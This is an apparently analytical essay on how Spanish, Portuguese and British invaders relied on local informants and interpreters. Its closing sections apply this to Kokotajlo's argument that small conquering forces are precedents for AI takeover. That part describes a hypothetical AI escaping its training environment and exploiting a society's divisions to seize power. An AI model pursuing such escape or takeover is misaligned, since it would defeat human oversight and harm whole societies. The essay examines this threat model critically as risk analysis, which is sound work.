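A small force on the march could only use quick methods to check an interpreter. The obvious one was a second interpreter, but this only worked if the two shared the same languages. Interpreters who worked in a chain, like Aguilar and Malintzin in 1519, could not correct each other. Coronado could check the Turk's account against that of Ysopete, who knew Quivira equally well, but he had to decide which of them to believe, and he chose the Turk, who had promised gold. Another interpreter also contradicted Felipillo's story of an Inca army, but the Spanish executed Atahualpa anyway.

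Invaders could also question people separately, as Cortés did with the spies in his camp at Tlaxcala. This was the best of the quick methods when the informants had not had time to agree on a story, but it was usually brutal. For example, when the Turk claimed that the people of Cicuye had taken gold bracelets from him, one of Coronado's captains went back to ask about them. The town's leaders said there were no bracelets, so he put two of them in chains, and the Spaniards held them for months. This lost Coronado the goodwill of a town that had welcomed him, and Castañeda thought that the people of the region stopped believing Spanish offers of peace from then on.

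Hostages made an ally's advice safer to trust, because his relatives would suffer if it was false. The Cempoalans who advised Cortés on the march were themselves his hostages. But taking hostages could not control a man like Enrique, who had no family within reach. Barbosa could threaten only Enrique himself, and if Pigafetta is right, those threats turned him against the expedition.

Marriage bound people more slowly. The lords of Tlaxcala gave daughters to Cortés's captains, which gave both sides grandchildren in common. Malintzin had a son by Cortés, and during the march to Honduras she married one of his men, Juan Jaramillo, with whom she had a daughter. Fitch says it isn't clear why she married him, but afterwards her children's prospects depended on the Spaniards. Marriage could also tie Europeans to local people. Gonzalo Guerrero, the castaway who would not join Cortés, had a Maya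 wife and three sons. The Company investigated James Kirkpatrick over his marriage at Hyderabad because it could no longer be sure whose interests he was serving.

Salaries gave informants a reason to keep working. Paying them required a steady income, which the East India Company had but Cortés in 1519 did not. Salaried men could still take money from others, and some munshis lost their posts over corruption.

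The most thorough remedy was to learn the language. Pigafetta made word lists as he travelled, and Levesque notes that after the massacre he had to do the interpreting himself. According to Oyzon, Filipinos can still recognise many of the words, but Pigafetta missed sounds that Italian lacks. He wrote *luy-a*, the word for ginger, as *luia*, which without the glottal stop means "weak". A list like his could help with simple trade but was hardly enough for negotiating an alliance. In 1800 the Company opened a college at Fort William in Calcutta to teach its young officials Indian languages. Training a competent speaker took years, and the college relied on Indian munshis for much of the teaching.

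### How two names became insults

"Malinche" was originally a respectful name, and Nahuatl speakers also used it for Cortés because he went about with her. Ríos Castaño finds that Mexico's ruling class then paid her little attention for about two centuries, until the early nineteenth century, when Mexicans were breaking with Spain and began to see the Aztecs as their ancestors. An anonymous novel of 1826, *Xicoténcatl*, contrasted her with a virtuous Indian heroine, and two plays on the same subject followed. She came to be seen as a Mexican Eve who had given the country away out of lust and ambition.

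The poet Octavio Paz took this further in his 1950 essay "Los hijos de la Malinche" ("The Sons of Malinche"). He made her the symbol of the women the conquerors had raped or seduced, and wrote that the Mexican people had not forgiven her betrayal. *Malinchismo* still means a preference for foreign things over Mexican ones.

Felipillo's name is a political insult in Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia and Chile. In one yearly re-enactment of Atahualpa's capture in northern Peru, Felipillo stands with the Spaniards while people mock him. When Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, visited Peru in 2003, critics called him President Bush's *felipillo*. Ríos Castaño observes that the chroniclers made Felipillo a traitor for love, but popular culture dropped the love story and remembers him as a liar. Popular culture did keep the sexual part of Malinche's story.

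Historians object to calling Malintzin and Felipillo traitors because neither had a nation to betray. Townsend makes this point about Malintzin, and it applies to Felipillo too, because he came from the coast, which the Incas had conquered. Calling them traitors also blames two captives for conquests in which whole states, such as Tlaxcala, chose to fight beside the Spaniards.

Mexican American women writers in the Chicana movement had a more personal objection. Their own community called many of them *vendidas* (sell-outs) for having careers in the United States and marrying outside the community, and they recognised the same accusation in attacks on Malinche. In Rosario Castellanos's poem "Malinche" (1972), the traitor is the mother, who sells her daughter. Some Chicana writers portrayed Malinche as a negotiator whose words prevented bloodshed. This portrayal is kinder than Paz's but not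 much better supported, since the warning she passed on at Cholula led to a massacre.

Enrique, by contrast, has been admired. Pigafetta accused him of a worse betrayal than anything the chroniclers could prove against Malintzin, but his supposed victims were the Europeans. Many people in the Philippines celebrate him as the first Filipino to sail round the world, although he probably came from Sumatra, and in Malaysian literature he is a hero called Panglima Awang.

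## Did most of the invaders' political knowledge come from insiders?

Invaders learned most of what they knew about local politics from local people. But they already knew how to reach the place, take a ruler hostage and judge a city's defences, and this sometimes mattered as much as knowing about local rivalries. Chroniclers who write that a captain "had learned" something rarely distinguish what informants told the captain from what he already knew, so we have to examine each decision separately.

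### What the invaders knew already

Cortés was the third Spanish captain in three years to explore the coast of Mexico. Hernández de Córdoba had sailed there in 1517 and Juan de Grijalva in 1518, and one pilot, Antón de Alaminos, guided all three expeditions. When Cortés left Cuba, he knew where to anchor, which towns were likely to fight, and that people on the Gulf coast would trade gold for glass beads. He had a captive interpreter from each earlier voyage, but he did not know who ruled the interior.

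Pizarro had also seen the edge of the country before he invaded it. On the last of his early voyages, in 1528, he reached Tumbes, then a prosperous Inca town, and what he saw helped him persuade the crown to license a conquest. By 1532 the town was in ruins, so his knowledge of it was out of date.

Spaniards had also practised conquest on smaller societies, so nobody in Mexico or Peru had to suggest seizing the ruler. By 1519 they had been fighting and ruling in the Caribbean for a quarter of a century, and Cortés had lived there for about fifteen years. In the 1490s Alonso de Hojeda had captured Caonabo, one of the main chiefs of Hispaniola, by a trick. Pizarro had served in Panama under Vasco Núñez de Balboa, who seized chiefs to extract gold and food. Covey finds the same habit in Europe. Pizarro's men knew from the ballads of El Cid that a knight held noble prisoners for ransom, and Spanish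 forces had profited from capturing the king of France at Pavia in 1525 and the pope in 1527. Pizarro was in Spain in 1529, when both events were recent. Cortés seized Moctezuma several years before Pavia, so the Caribbean is more likely his model. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, agrees that the Spanish had a policy of seizing the king both before and after Tenochtitlan.

*Old World Princes And New World Potentates*, a study of how the Spanish described the rulers they met, notes that conquistadors sought out the highest authority wherever they went but found it difficult, in an unfamiliar culture, to be certain who really mattered. Pizarro, for example, needed local people to tell him that Atahualpa was not the acknowledged Inca.

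Invaders could see physical things for themselves. Cortés noticed that Tenochtitlan stood in a lake and that its causeways could trap him. Soon after he arrived, he had his shipbuilder start four brigantines, small sailing ships, in case he had to escape by water. He later built more for the siege and wrote that "the key to the war lay with them".

Observation was a much less reliable guide to what people believed. The Portuguese had been visiting the Malabar coast of south-west India since 1498, but in 1510 they were still inclined to think Hindus followed a form of Christianity, according to Stephens's *Rulers of India*, a Victorian biography of the governor Afonso de Albuquerque. The Portuguese seem to have generalised from the real Christians on the coast.

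Maps and papers could replace some informants. Moctezuma had the coast painted for Cortés, who also consulted the city's mapmakers. After the Company killed Tipu Sultan in 1799, it took the papers in his palace, and William Kirkpatrick, an officer who read Persian, published some of the letters in English. But these sources also came from insiders. Nahua painters had made the map and Tipu's secretaries had written the letters, which the Company obtained too late to use against him.

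Learning languages and surveying territory took longest. James Rennell surveyed Bengal for the Company in the 1760s and 1770s, after Plassey. Colin Mackenzie surveyed Mysore after Tipu's defeat, with Indian assistants who collected and translated local histories for him. This work helped the Company govern and tax what it already held. But Bayly, whom Roque quotes, says that colonial knowledge derived to a considerable extent from indigenous knowledge, "torn out of context and distorted by fear and prejudice".

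### A pirate's advice at Goa

The Portuguese who conquered Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 had more experience of the region they invaded than Cortés or Pizarro had of theirs. They had fought Calicut, the main port of the Malabar coast, for years. In January 1510 Fernão de Coutinho, a nobleman newly arrived from Portugal with orders to destroy the city, landed there against Albuquerque's advice. When twenty or thirty Nairs, Calicut's warriors, came at him with swords and shields, he chuckled and asked whether this was the Calicut that terrified everyone in Portugal. He didn't need a local informant to learn of the danger, because his companion Gaspar Pereira warned him that these men would give trouble. The Nairs killed Coutinho and more than eighty others.

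Albuquerque was wounded at Calicut, but by February he was at sea again with more than twenty ships. *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* (Al-Qasimi, 2025) prints the minutes of a council Albuquerque held on 13 February. He told his captains that he knew "for certain" from a man called Khwaja Bequin and from other Muslims that the lord of Goa was dead, and that the son was a hopeless captain who feared an attack. He still argued against attacking, because if they took Goa they would have to defend it, which a passing fleet couldn't do. He preferred to capture Aden and go on into the Red Sea, where, he had heard, the sultan of Egypt was building warships. Some captains wanted to raid Goa on the way, and one dismissed it as a port of no importance.

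Timoja, a Hindu corsair based at Honavar, south of Goa, changed Albuquerque's mind. Vasco da Gama had burned several of Timoja's ships in 1502, but Timoja had since made friends with the Portuguese. According to Stephens, he told Albuquerque that the lord of Goa was dead and that the nobles were quarrelling. The captains then agreed unanimously to postpone the Red Sea expedition and attack Goa.

Albuquerque had already heard that Yusuf Adil Shah, the sultan of Bijapur, who held Goa, was dead, so Timoja contributed news of a quarrel among the nobles, his own boats and the prospect of a local ally. The sultan was in fact alive and inland. Several informants had agreed that he was dead, presumably because they had all heard the same rumour in the same ports.

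Timoja was right that the city would fall easily. Yusuf had doubled the taxes and his garrison had treated the Hindu population cruelly, and Goa surrendered without a fight in early March. But Yusuf returned with a reported 60,000 men and retook the city in May. The Portuguese ships could not cross the sandbar during the monsoon, so the crews were stuck in the river mouth until August, short of food. Albuquerque's objection in February had been correct, but he had set it aside because of Timoja, who knew a great deal about Goa and was wrong about whether its ruler could return.

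Timoja's later reports were better. In August he told Albuquerque that Yusuf had left three days after the fleet and that people near the city had revolted. In the autumn he added that Yusuf was now too far inland to help and that the garrison had no more than 4,000 men. After occupying Goa for over two months, the Portuguese knew its walls and harbour, but they could hardly have followed Yusuf's movements inland without someone like Timoja. On 25 November Albuquerque attacked with 1,700 Portuguese and many local troops, took the city, and had its Muslim inhabitants killed.

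Insiders may have done more than this. Zain al-Din, a Muslim historian writing in Malabar in the sixteenth century, repeats a story that the Portuguese bribed some of Goa's leading inhabitants before the second attack. Stephens says that the story "had no foundation in fact", but he gives no evidence. He also relies heavily on the *Commentaries*, compiled by Albuquerque's son, who had good reason to prefer an account of a gallant assault. Zain al-Din had a motive for repeating the story too, since a betrayal would have made the defeat less humiliating. He introduces it with "it is said", so he may not have been sure of it.

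### Letters from Malacca

King Manuel of Portugal wanted a fortress at Malacca, a major trading port on the Malay coast, before any of his ships had been there. In 1506 he was sending half of a prefabricated wooden fort to India, intended for Malacca. He had learned from merchants' reports that the port was important and didn't need an informant to form the plan.

The first Portuguese squadron reached Malacca in 1509 under Diogo Lopes de Sequeira. According to the chroniclers, the sultan's chief minister planned to murder the officers at a banquet, and a Javanese woman in love with one of the men on board swam to the ships to warn them. The officers stayed on board. The Malays then captured Ruy de Araújo, who was running the trading post ashore, and about twenty of his men, and Sequeira sailed away without them. The warning resembles the one at Cholula, where a woman wanted Malintzin to marry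 her son, and the romantic details may be embellishment in both cases.

Araújo got a letter out to Albuquerque in India with the help of a Hindu merchant named Ninachatu. He wrote that nineteen prisoners were still alive and that their captors had tortured them to make them convert. He also reported that the city had about ten thousand houses, nearly all of wood and thatch, and some four thousand fighting men with poor weapons. He asked Albuquerque not to mention Ninachatu's kindness, because Muslims on the Malabar coast might report it to Malacca.

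Albuquerque reached Malacca in the summer of 1511 with about 1,400 men. For weeks he demanded the prisoners, and the sultan refused to hand them over without a treaty. Araújo wrote again to say that Gujarati merchants were working day and night on the stockades, that the sultan would give up the prisoners only under compulsion, and that if Albuquerque meant to attack he should do it quickly. Albuquerque sent boats to burn ships in the harbour and houses on the waterfront, and the sultan freed the prisoners at once, as Araújo had predicted. Araújo then told Albuquerque that the key to the city was the bridge joining its two halves. The Portuguese took the bridge on 25 July, withdrew exhausted that evening, and captured the city in a second assault in August.

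It is hard to say whether Araújo was an insider. He was Portuguese, but he had spent nearly two years in Malacca, as Aguilar had spent eight among the Maya. In a letter to the king printed in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, a convert who took the name Francisco d'Albuquerque says that Araújo and his fellow prisoners were so ignorant of the country's customs and speech that it was scarcely believable, while he himself had learned both in under a month. He was seeking royal favour, so the comparison is suspect. Araújo may still have known little of the language, since he could see the stockades for himself and hear the rest from Ninachatu.

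### Ten decisions

The table was compiled for this report, not taken from a historian, and covers ten choices that did much to decide a conquest. The last column lists any source of information that did not depend on a local person or a resident captive.

| Decision | What the invader had to know | Who supplied it | Another source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés makes for Moctezuma's capital, 1519 | That a rich ruler lived inland | People on the coast | In part: gold from the 1518 voyage |
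| Cortés seeks an alliance with Tlaxcala, 1519 | That Tlaxcala was Moctezuma's enemy | Cempoalans | No |
| Cortés strikes first at Cholula, 1519 | That the city meant to attack him | Tlaxcalans, a Cholulan woman, a captive | No: he saw stones and pits, but not what they were for |
| Cortés seizes Moctezuma, 1519 or 1520 | That holding a ruler gave power over his subjects | Caribbean practice and his own observation | Not needed |
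| Cortés builds ships for the siege, 1520–21 | How the lake and causeways lay | His own observation | Not needed |
| Pizarro marches to Cajamarca, 1532 | Where Atahualpa was, and that he was at war | Coastal lords, an Inca official, envoys | No |
| Pizarro seizes Atahualpa, 1532 | That holding a ruler gave power over his subjects | Spanish practice and a visit to the camp | Not needed |
| Albuquerque attacks Goa, March 1510 | That its people and nobles would not defend it | Timoja and others | No |
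| Albuquerque attacks Malacca at the bridge, 1511 | That the bridge was the key to the city | Araújo | In part: his fleet lay off the city for weeks |
| Clive backs Mir Jafar, 1757 | That the nawab's commanders would desert him | The plotters, through Watts | No |

Informants supplied the important knowledge in seven of the ten decisions, and in five of those the invaders had no other way to get it in time. In the other three, the invaders used their own knowledge to decide how to attack someone rather than whom to side with. Cholula is the weakest case because the knowledge may have been false.

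Choosing different decisions would change the count. Including Chandernagore and the gate at Ghazni would raise the informants' total, while including the daily tactics of any siege would raise the invaders'. The table also covers only successful invasions, and at Rangoon in 1824 the Company had nobody to ask and still eventually won. Even so, the general pattern agrees with Townsend's account. Although she stresses Spanish technology above everything else, she accepts that Cortés quickly learned from his interpreters how strong the Mexica army was, what terms the Mexica offered the cities they subdued, and that his best strategy was to turn people against them.

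Several of these people were arguably not insiders. Aguilar was a Spaniard, Araújo was Portuguese, and Malintzin and Pizarro's interpreters had never agreed to help. If captives and castaways don't count as insiders, only the Malacca entry changes, because Araújo was the source there, and the split becomes six to four. Most of the informants in the remaining six insider entries had aims of their own, although the Cempoalans who marched with Cortés were his hostages.

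Taking away the invaders' captives and castaways changes the result much more, especially for small forces that had just arrived. People on the coast could still have given Cortés and Pizarro the same information, but nobody in the camp would have understood it. Of the seven decisions that depended on informants, Albuquerque's attack on Goa and Clive's deal with Mir Jafar would probably have gone ahead, because the Portuguese and the Company had traded in India long enough to find other interpreters. The Spaniards would have had to wait until somebody learned a language. The two seizures would also have been harder, since Malintzin persuaded Moctezuma to go quietly and interpreters carried Pizarro's offers of friendship to Atahualpa.

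### Todorov and the mastery of signs

The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov proposed a very different explanation in *The Conquest of America*, published in French in 1982 and in English in 1984. His theory was that Cortés won because the Spaniards were better at using and interpreting signs. But Todorov was mainly interested in a moral question. His separate essay *The Morality of Conquest* takes the conquest of Mexico as the clearest example of how people behave towards a society unlike their own.

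Todorov distinguished communication between people, which is about what to do, from communication with the world through omens, calendars and gods, which is about how to know what is coming. He thought the Mexica relied on the latter, so Moctezuma consulted his priests about the strangers and froze when he came to believe they were gods. Cortés sought interpreters before gold, asked questions everywhere, and adapted what he said to his listeners' beliefs. Todorov denied that the Mexica were naturally inferior, and noted that they learned Spanish while the Spaniards did not learn Nahuatl. Kirkus Reviews (1984) found originality and passion in the book, along with "a fair amount of intellectual hocus-pocus".

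Some evidence supports Todorov's picture of Cortés as a manipulator of signs. Nahuatl speakers called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards took to mean god but which could also mean a capricious spirit or the person who impersonated one in a ceremony. Díaz del Castillo recalls that Cortés took advantage of the word by sending an old musketeer named Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, into the forest with some local allies. Heredia fired his gun along the way, and the chiefs announced that they were bringing a *teotl* to kill the Mexica. But Cortés could use the word this way only after someone had explained it to him.

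His picture of the Mexica is much less well supported. Most of the evidence for a paralysed Moctezuma comes from the Florentine Codex. Townsend, following Lockhart, argues that its book on the conquest reads like a fable, with comets and a terrified ruler, until the Spanish attack on a religious festival in 1520, and like a military record from then on. The old men whom Sahagún's students interviewed in the 1550s could have fought in the war, but they would not have sat in Moctezuma's council, and his closest advisers were dead.

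The students also had a reason to want omens, because they came from the families of priests and nobles, whom others could blame for failing to see the Spaniards coming. Felipe Fernández-Armesto, a historian of exploration, found that the codex's omens closely match passages in Greek and Latin books available to the students. Susan Gillespie examined every sixteenth-century text that mentions the god Quetzalcoatl and found that the familiar story, in which he sailed away and would return, did not exist until Sahagún edited the codex in the 1560s.

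According to Townsend's summary, Inga Clendinnen, a historian of the Mexica, found from studying the warriors' actions that they respected the horses but despised the Spaniards. When they had the chance, they killed Spaniards with a blow to the back of the head, as they did criminals. She found no sign that they followed astrology in the final campaign. They sacrificed prisoners mainly where other Spaniards could watch and be frightened, which was also a skilful use of signs. In a 1991 essay, Clendinnen had argued that Cortés misread the Mexica as badly as they misread him. Moctezuma meant his gifts to display his wealth and superiority, but Cortés took them for bribes or signs of weakness.

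Restall objects to the framing of the question. *Seven Myths* treats as myths both the idea that Spaniards and native people understood each other well and the idea that they constantly misunderstood each other. If both sides usually got their meaning across well enough, a Spanish gift for communication can't explain much. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, his broader complaint is that the usual story makes Native people seem invisible or powerless. A review in The New York Review of Books says he regards the European narratives as "mythistories", based on the record but shaped for political gain. These narratives include Cortés's own letters, which are Todorov's best evidence that Cortés was a master communicator.

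Not everyone thinks the Mexica were as practical as Townsend suggests. Davíd Carrasco, reviewing a later book of hers, cites many scholars who have shown that cosmology and ritual guided Mexica life. The two views are compatible, since people can be both religious and practical, as Cortés was when he had masses said and posted sentries. But the claim that religion shaped how the Mexica received the Spaniards needs better evidence than the first chapters of the codex.

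Todorov's theory has another problem, which follows from the table. If Cortés mastered the signs of Mexico, it was because Malintzin, Aguilar, the Cempoalans and the Tlaxcalans interpreted most of them for him. He deserves credit for asking and for seeing how he could use the answers. But the command of language and etiquette he relied on belonged mainly to local people, so it cannot be evidence that Europeans were better at communicating.

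### What Moctezuma and Atahualpa knew

Moctezuma had better information about Cortés than Cortés had about him, at least until they met. After lookouts sighted a Spanish ship in 1517, he kept watch on the sea from several points. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the number of men, boats and "deer", as the Mexica called the horses. During the march inland, according to the codex, some messengers were arriving as others were leaving, and Cortés noticed Moctezuma's agents in every town. The Spaniards preached the same sermon so often on the way that when they met Moctezuma, he asked them not to repeat it because he already knew the arguments.

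Moctezuma's network also got news from the coast before Cortés's own did. In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger army to arrest Cortés. In almost every account except Cortés's letter, Moctezuma's messengers brought the news first and Moctezuma told Cortés.

Cortés told the king that he seized Moctezuma within a week of arriving, in November 1519. Townsend, drawing on the historian Francis Brooks, thinks it more likely that he did so in April 1520, when he needed a hostage to impress Narváez's men. She notes that one conquistador remembered Cortés keeping his men so close to their quarters that nobody went a musket shot away without permission. The Dominican Diego Durán, who wrote from Nahuatl sources, mentions eighty days of confinement, which also fits April. If she is right, Cortés had months to observe before he acted, and the news that prompted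 him came from Moctezuma.

Moctezuma had little context for the Spaniards' arrival. According to Durán, he had priests and wise men search their books and traditions for any mention of such strangers, and they found nothing. Only one man offered anything useful, saying that the first explorers had come to scout the route and that others would follow. Townsend contrasts this with the German artist Albrecht Dürer, who admired Mexica treasures at an exhibition in Brussels in July 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell. Europeans had ships and printing presses, so news of Mexico could reach people who might invest in it or sail there. This communication advantage differs from the one Todorov describes, because it has little to do with how well anyone understood Moctezuma's thinking.

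Atahualpa also knew a lot about the Spaniards. His envoys had visited Pizarro's camp, and Maizabilica of Poechos had warned him how the Spaniards treated chiefs. In Betanzos's account, an Inca noble who had been among the Spaniards reported that they were thieves, not gods, and offered to kill them. When Atahualpa entered the square at Cajamarca and saw nobody, he suspected the Spaniards had fled and sent people to search the surrounding buildings. They found the Spaniards hiding there, as Covey recounts. Atahualpa summoned them to come out, as an Inca ruler could summon his subjects.

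At Goa, Yusuf Adil Shah had informants inside the invading force. Portuguese deserters told him that the men on the ships were starving, and Muslim women whom Albuquerque held hostage also passed on news. Yusuf sent messengers to offer the Portuguese food, saying he wanted to beat them with the sword and not by hunger. Albuquerque gathered all the wine and provisions he had been saving for the sick and set them out for the messengers to see.

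### Facts and the use of facts

When the Cempoalans told Cortés that Tlaxcala hated Moctezuma, they told him something everyone in the region knew, including Moctezuma. Informants gave invaders common local knowledge, which made them less ignorant but gave them no advantage over the rulers they were fighting. To gain an advantage, invaders had to be able to use that knowledge in ways local people could not.

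Informants could tell Cortés whom to approach, but Townsend thinks people joined him because he could hurt them or their enemies, and because more ships kept coming. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, and that the Tlaxcalans then chose to become vassals rather than see their houses destroyed. After the Mexica drove him out of Tenochtitlan, he attacked unfriendly towns within days, and others came to terms. Many of his allies left after the Mexica captured and sacrificed some forty Spaniards during the siege. In Cortés's account, they came back after a ship had brought him powder and crossbows. The Tlaxcalans' own ambitions must have mattered too, since many people whom the Spaniards terrified never fought beside them.

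Invaders already knew some ways to exploit local quarrels when they arrived. Cortés played the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans off against each other, and Pizarro made Atahualpa false offers of help. But informants who reported a quarrel often also suggested how to exploit it. The Cempoalans proposed the alliance with Tlaxcala, and Moctezuma proposed having Cacamatzin's own men kidnap him. Timoja proposed a target to Albuquerque and brought boats, and Yar Lutf Khan and Mir Jafar each came to Watts with a plan to replace the nawab.

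People could also have a fact and fail to see what it meant. Coutinho heard about the Nairs, and Macnaghten heard Mohan Lal's warnings in Kabul. Atahualpa's men had seen the ambush from inside, so he knew where the Spaniards were. But he probably did not know that Spaniards habitually seized rulers, and without that knowledge he could take the men in the buildings for frightened strangers. Some of them were frightened, and one witness remembered men wetting themselves in terror.

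Cortés could succeed without understanding what was happening. Historians have long asked why Moctezuma let him into Tenochtitlan, and have suggested cowardice, caution or a wish to wait for the dry season. Townsend argues that Moctezuma wanted to avoid a battle, because he knew by then that the Spaniards won in open country. Subject towns put up with Mexica rule in return for peace and for living close to power, and a costly battle outside the capital, even a victorious one, would have shown them that the Mexica were vulnerable. She infers this from how the empire worked, though López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain, had given much the same reason in 1552. She thinks Cortés did not yet know the country's politics well enough to see it. If she is right, he entered the city because of a political fact that none of his informants seems to have explained to him.

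## Does an AI start without the local knowledge that invaders had to acquire?

Cortés won without understanding much of what was happening around him. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) drew a lesson from this for artificial intelligence in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He warned readers that he was not a historian and had not looked into the cases in detail. He had started with Cortés and Pizarro, guessed that there was a third conqueror like them at about the same time, and found Afonso de Albuquerque the same day.

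### Three conquerors and a small AI

Kokotajlo was answering the common view that an AI, which would probably begin in one laboratory with hardly any money, could take over the world only with godlike powers that outweighed the rest of the world combined. In a comment under the forum copy of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he calls this the "China Argument". The argument is that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful human. He offers the three conquests as counterexamples.

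In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each won despite four handicaps. They had a tiny fraction of their enemies' resources, their technology and cunning were only slightly better, their own sides were divided, and they began with "very little data about the world". Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire and set out to conquer it without knowing what weapons or tactics he would meet. Kokotajlo thinks Pizarro and Albuquerque knew more at the start, but still had to learn along the way who held power and who was quarrelling with whom. He expects a superhuman AI to be good at this kind of learning, so it might be dangerous even if it began with very little knowledge.

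He uses "cunning" to mean strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors knew when they could break their word, which outrages people would tolerate, and how to win allies. He attributes this to experience, which the Spaniards had gained in the Caribbean and the Portuguese had gained over a century of building forts around Africa. To show that better equipment can't be the whole explanation, he imagines Cortés giving all of his to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country much better than Cortés did.

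Nobody can run that experiment, and Tlaxcalans with horses and steel might have done well. Even if Kokotajlo is right about the 500 warriors, he has shown only that local knowledge was not enough by itself. Cortés had local knowledge too, through Malintzin, the Cempoalans and the Tlaxcalans. The post does not mention Malintzin or any other interpreter, and some of what it attributes to cunning, such as the alliance with Tlaxcala, came from local people's advice.

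In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The winner offers people a ruler they expect others to accept too, and each victory brings him allies for the next battle. This describes what Cortés did better than a contest of weapons does. It also gives go-betweens a larger role, since somebody has to carry the offers.

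### What the commenters objected to

Most of the argument under the post was about disease. Matthew Barnett and a user called Lucy.ea8 thought that Kokotajlo had underrated it, and Barnett said that historians mainly attribute the American conquests to smallpox and other Old World diseases. Kokotajlo answered that disease had no part in Albuquerque's victories, but added the caveat that the lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct.

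The withdrawal seems too confident. Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and seized Moctezuma before smallpox reached the city, which supports Kokotajlo. But he then lost the city and retook it only after the epidemic.

Another commenter thought the Spaniards' technology had been overwhelming, since obsidian blades shattered on steel. Kokotajlo replied that the gap had seemed modest in theory but proved enormous in battle, and that people might underestimate an AI's better drones and software in the same way.

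When asked about failed conquerors after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Coronado's expedition to Quivira roughly fits this description. Leaving out such failures makes a small force look more likely to win than it was, though Kokotajlo could reply that none of those parties met an empire worth taking.

Two other objections relate more closely to insiders. One commenter suggested that the exploitation was mutual, because the Spaniards' allies had found a new way to beat Tenochtitlan and then lost the struggle that followed. Another, commenting on the talk, pointed out that the Spaniards at first did not speak the local languages, governed through local elites, and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Someone else inferred that Spanish control must have been loose, since the Spaniards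 had few connections to informal power structures. Kokotajlo replied mainly that empires usually gain more from conquered territory than it costs to hold. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain how an invader without local elites would have governed.

He still endorsed the post when he reviewed it later, and he thinks the question matters for estimates of risk. He complains that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on AI risk, put the chance of takeover at only 40 per cent even assuming that a power-seeking AI had escaped and caused a trillion dollars in damage. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, links back to the conquistadors.

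### The reply, in premises

Someone could accept everything Kokotajlo says about the size of the forces and still deny that they set a precedent for AI. The argument would go like this:

1. Conquerors learned about local politics mainly from insiders.
2. An AI has no such insiders.
3. Without insiders, an AI could not exploit a society's divisions.
4. So an AI would lack what made conquest by small forces possible.

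The historical premise is fairly well supported, since informants supplied the key knowledge in seven of the ten decisions examined earlier. The premise that an AI has no insiders is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody has agreed to help the AI, or that the AI lacks the language, information and access that insiders provided. The conclusion follows only if the AI lacks those things. If Cortés had already spoken courtly Nahuatl and read a history of Tlaxcala, he would have needed Malintzin much less.

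Kokotajlo's own example makes the reply look stronger than it now is. He imagined an AI that had worked out that it was in a training environment and hacked its way out, knowing "a few general facts about its creators but not much else". He wrote this a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, which showed how much a system could learn from text. Developers now train the leading systems on a large part of what people have put online, including newspapers, histories, court judgments, parliamentary debates and arguments between neighbours. A system trained this way would start out knowing who holds power, which invaders had to learn by asking people on the coast.

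That weakens both Kokotajlo's analogy and the reply to it. If an AI starts with a great deal of data, a conqueror who started with very little is a poor model for it. But his conclusion becomes easier to defend, because he needed the conquests to show that ignorance did not prevent success, and an AI might be less ignorant than the conquerors were.

### Language

Cortés needed four translations to get one question answered through Aguilar and Malintzin, while a system that can converse in Nahuatl needs none. The leading models translate well between dozens of widely written languages. They can also switch between formal and casual registers, something Felipillo apparently could not do at Cajamarca. And they can speak to many people at once, whereas the Spaniards had a single channel to Moctezuma's nobles for months.

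The models learn from text, so they usually do worse in languages that are spoken much more than they are written. Southern Quechua and Nahuatl have millions of speakers between them but much less writing online than Danish, and the writing that exists may not reflect how people in a particular valley talk. Translation errors in these languages are also harder to catch, because the user who needs the translation can't judge it. An official relying on a model for a rare highland dialect would be in roughly the same position as the French secretary at Pondicherry who knew no Tamil.

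However, the reply to Kokotajlo is weakest on language, because Pizarro waited years for his captives to learn Spanish, while an AI could use most of the world's widely spoken languages from its first day.

### How well do models know party politics?

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a convenient test of political knowledge before each federal election. Voters use this questionnaire, the Wahl-O-Mat, to compare their views with the parties'. The parties themselves state whether they agree with each proposition, disagree or are neutral, so their answers are on record.

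*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers turned these answers into a test. They collected 4,788 positions from 64 parties across the elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. They gave a model the proposition, the party and the year, in German, and asked which position the party took. The parties agreed in 47.5 per cent of cases, disagreed in 39.7 per cent and were neutral in the rest, so a model that always answered "agree" would score 47.5 per cent.

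*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, reports results on a collection of the same size. DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, had the top score of 67.1 per cent, about twenty points above the score for always agreeing. The best model from Mistral, a French company, scored 61 per cent. Medium-sized and large European models had medians of about 59 per cent, but small ones had a median of 31 per cent, worse than random guessing among three answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the same as R1, so size did not explain all the differences.

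These scores probably understate what an AI could find out. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the parties' answers for that year's election came out, so it could only infer their positions on those propositions from their past. Most of the 64 parties are also tiny, and newspapers rarely cover them. An AI with a search engine could look up the official answers, and newer models may do better even without one.

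But looking things up does not always solve the problem. *Polistemics* (2026) summarises earlier studies of systems that retrieve documents before answering and of systems already in public use, whose answers deviated from parties' official positions by 25 to 54 per cent. When a document contradicted a model's training, the model could favour evidence that fitted its training, and it did so more when its prior was strong. An informant bringing surprising news to such a system might have the same trouble Mohan Lal had in Kabul.

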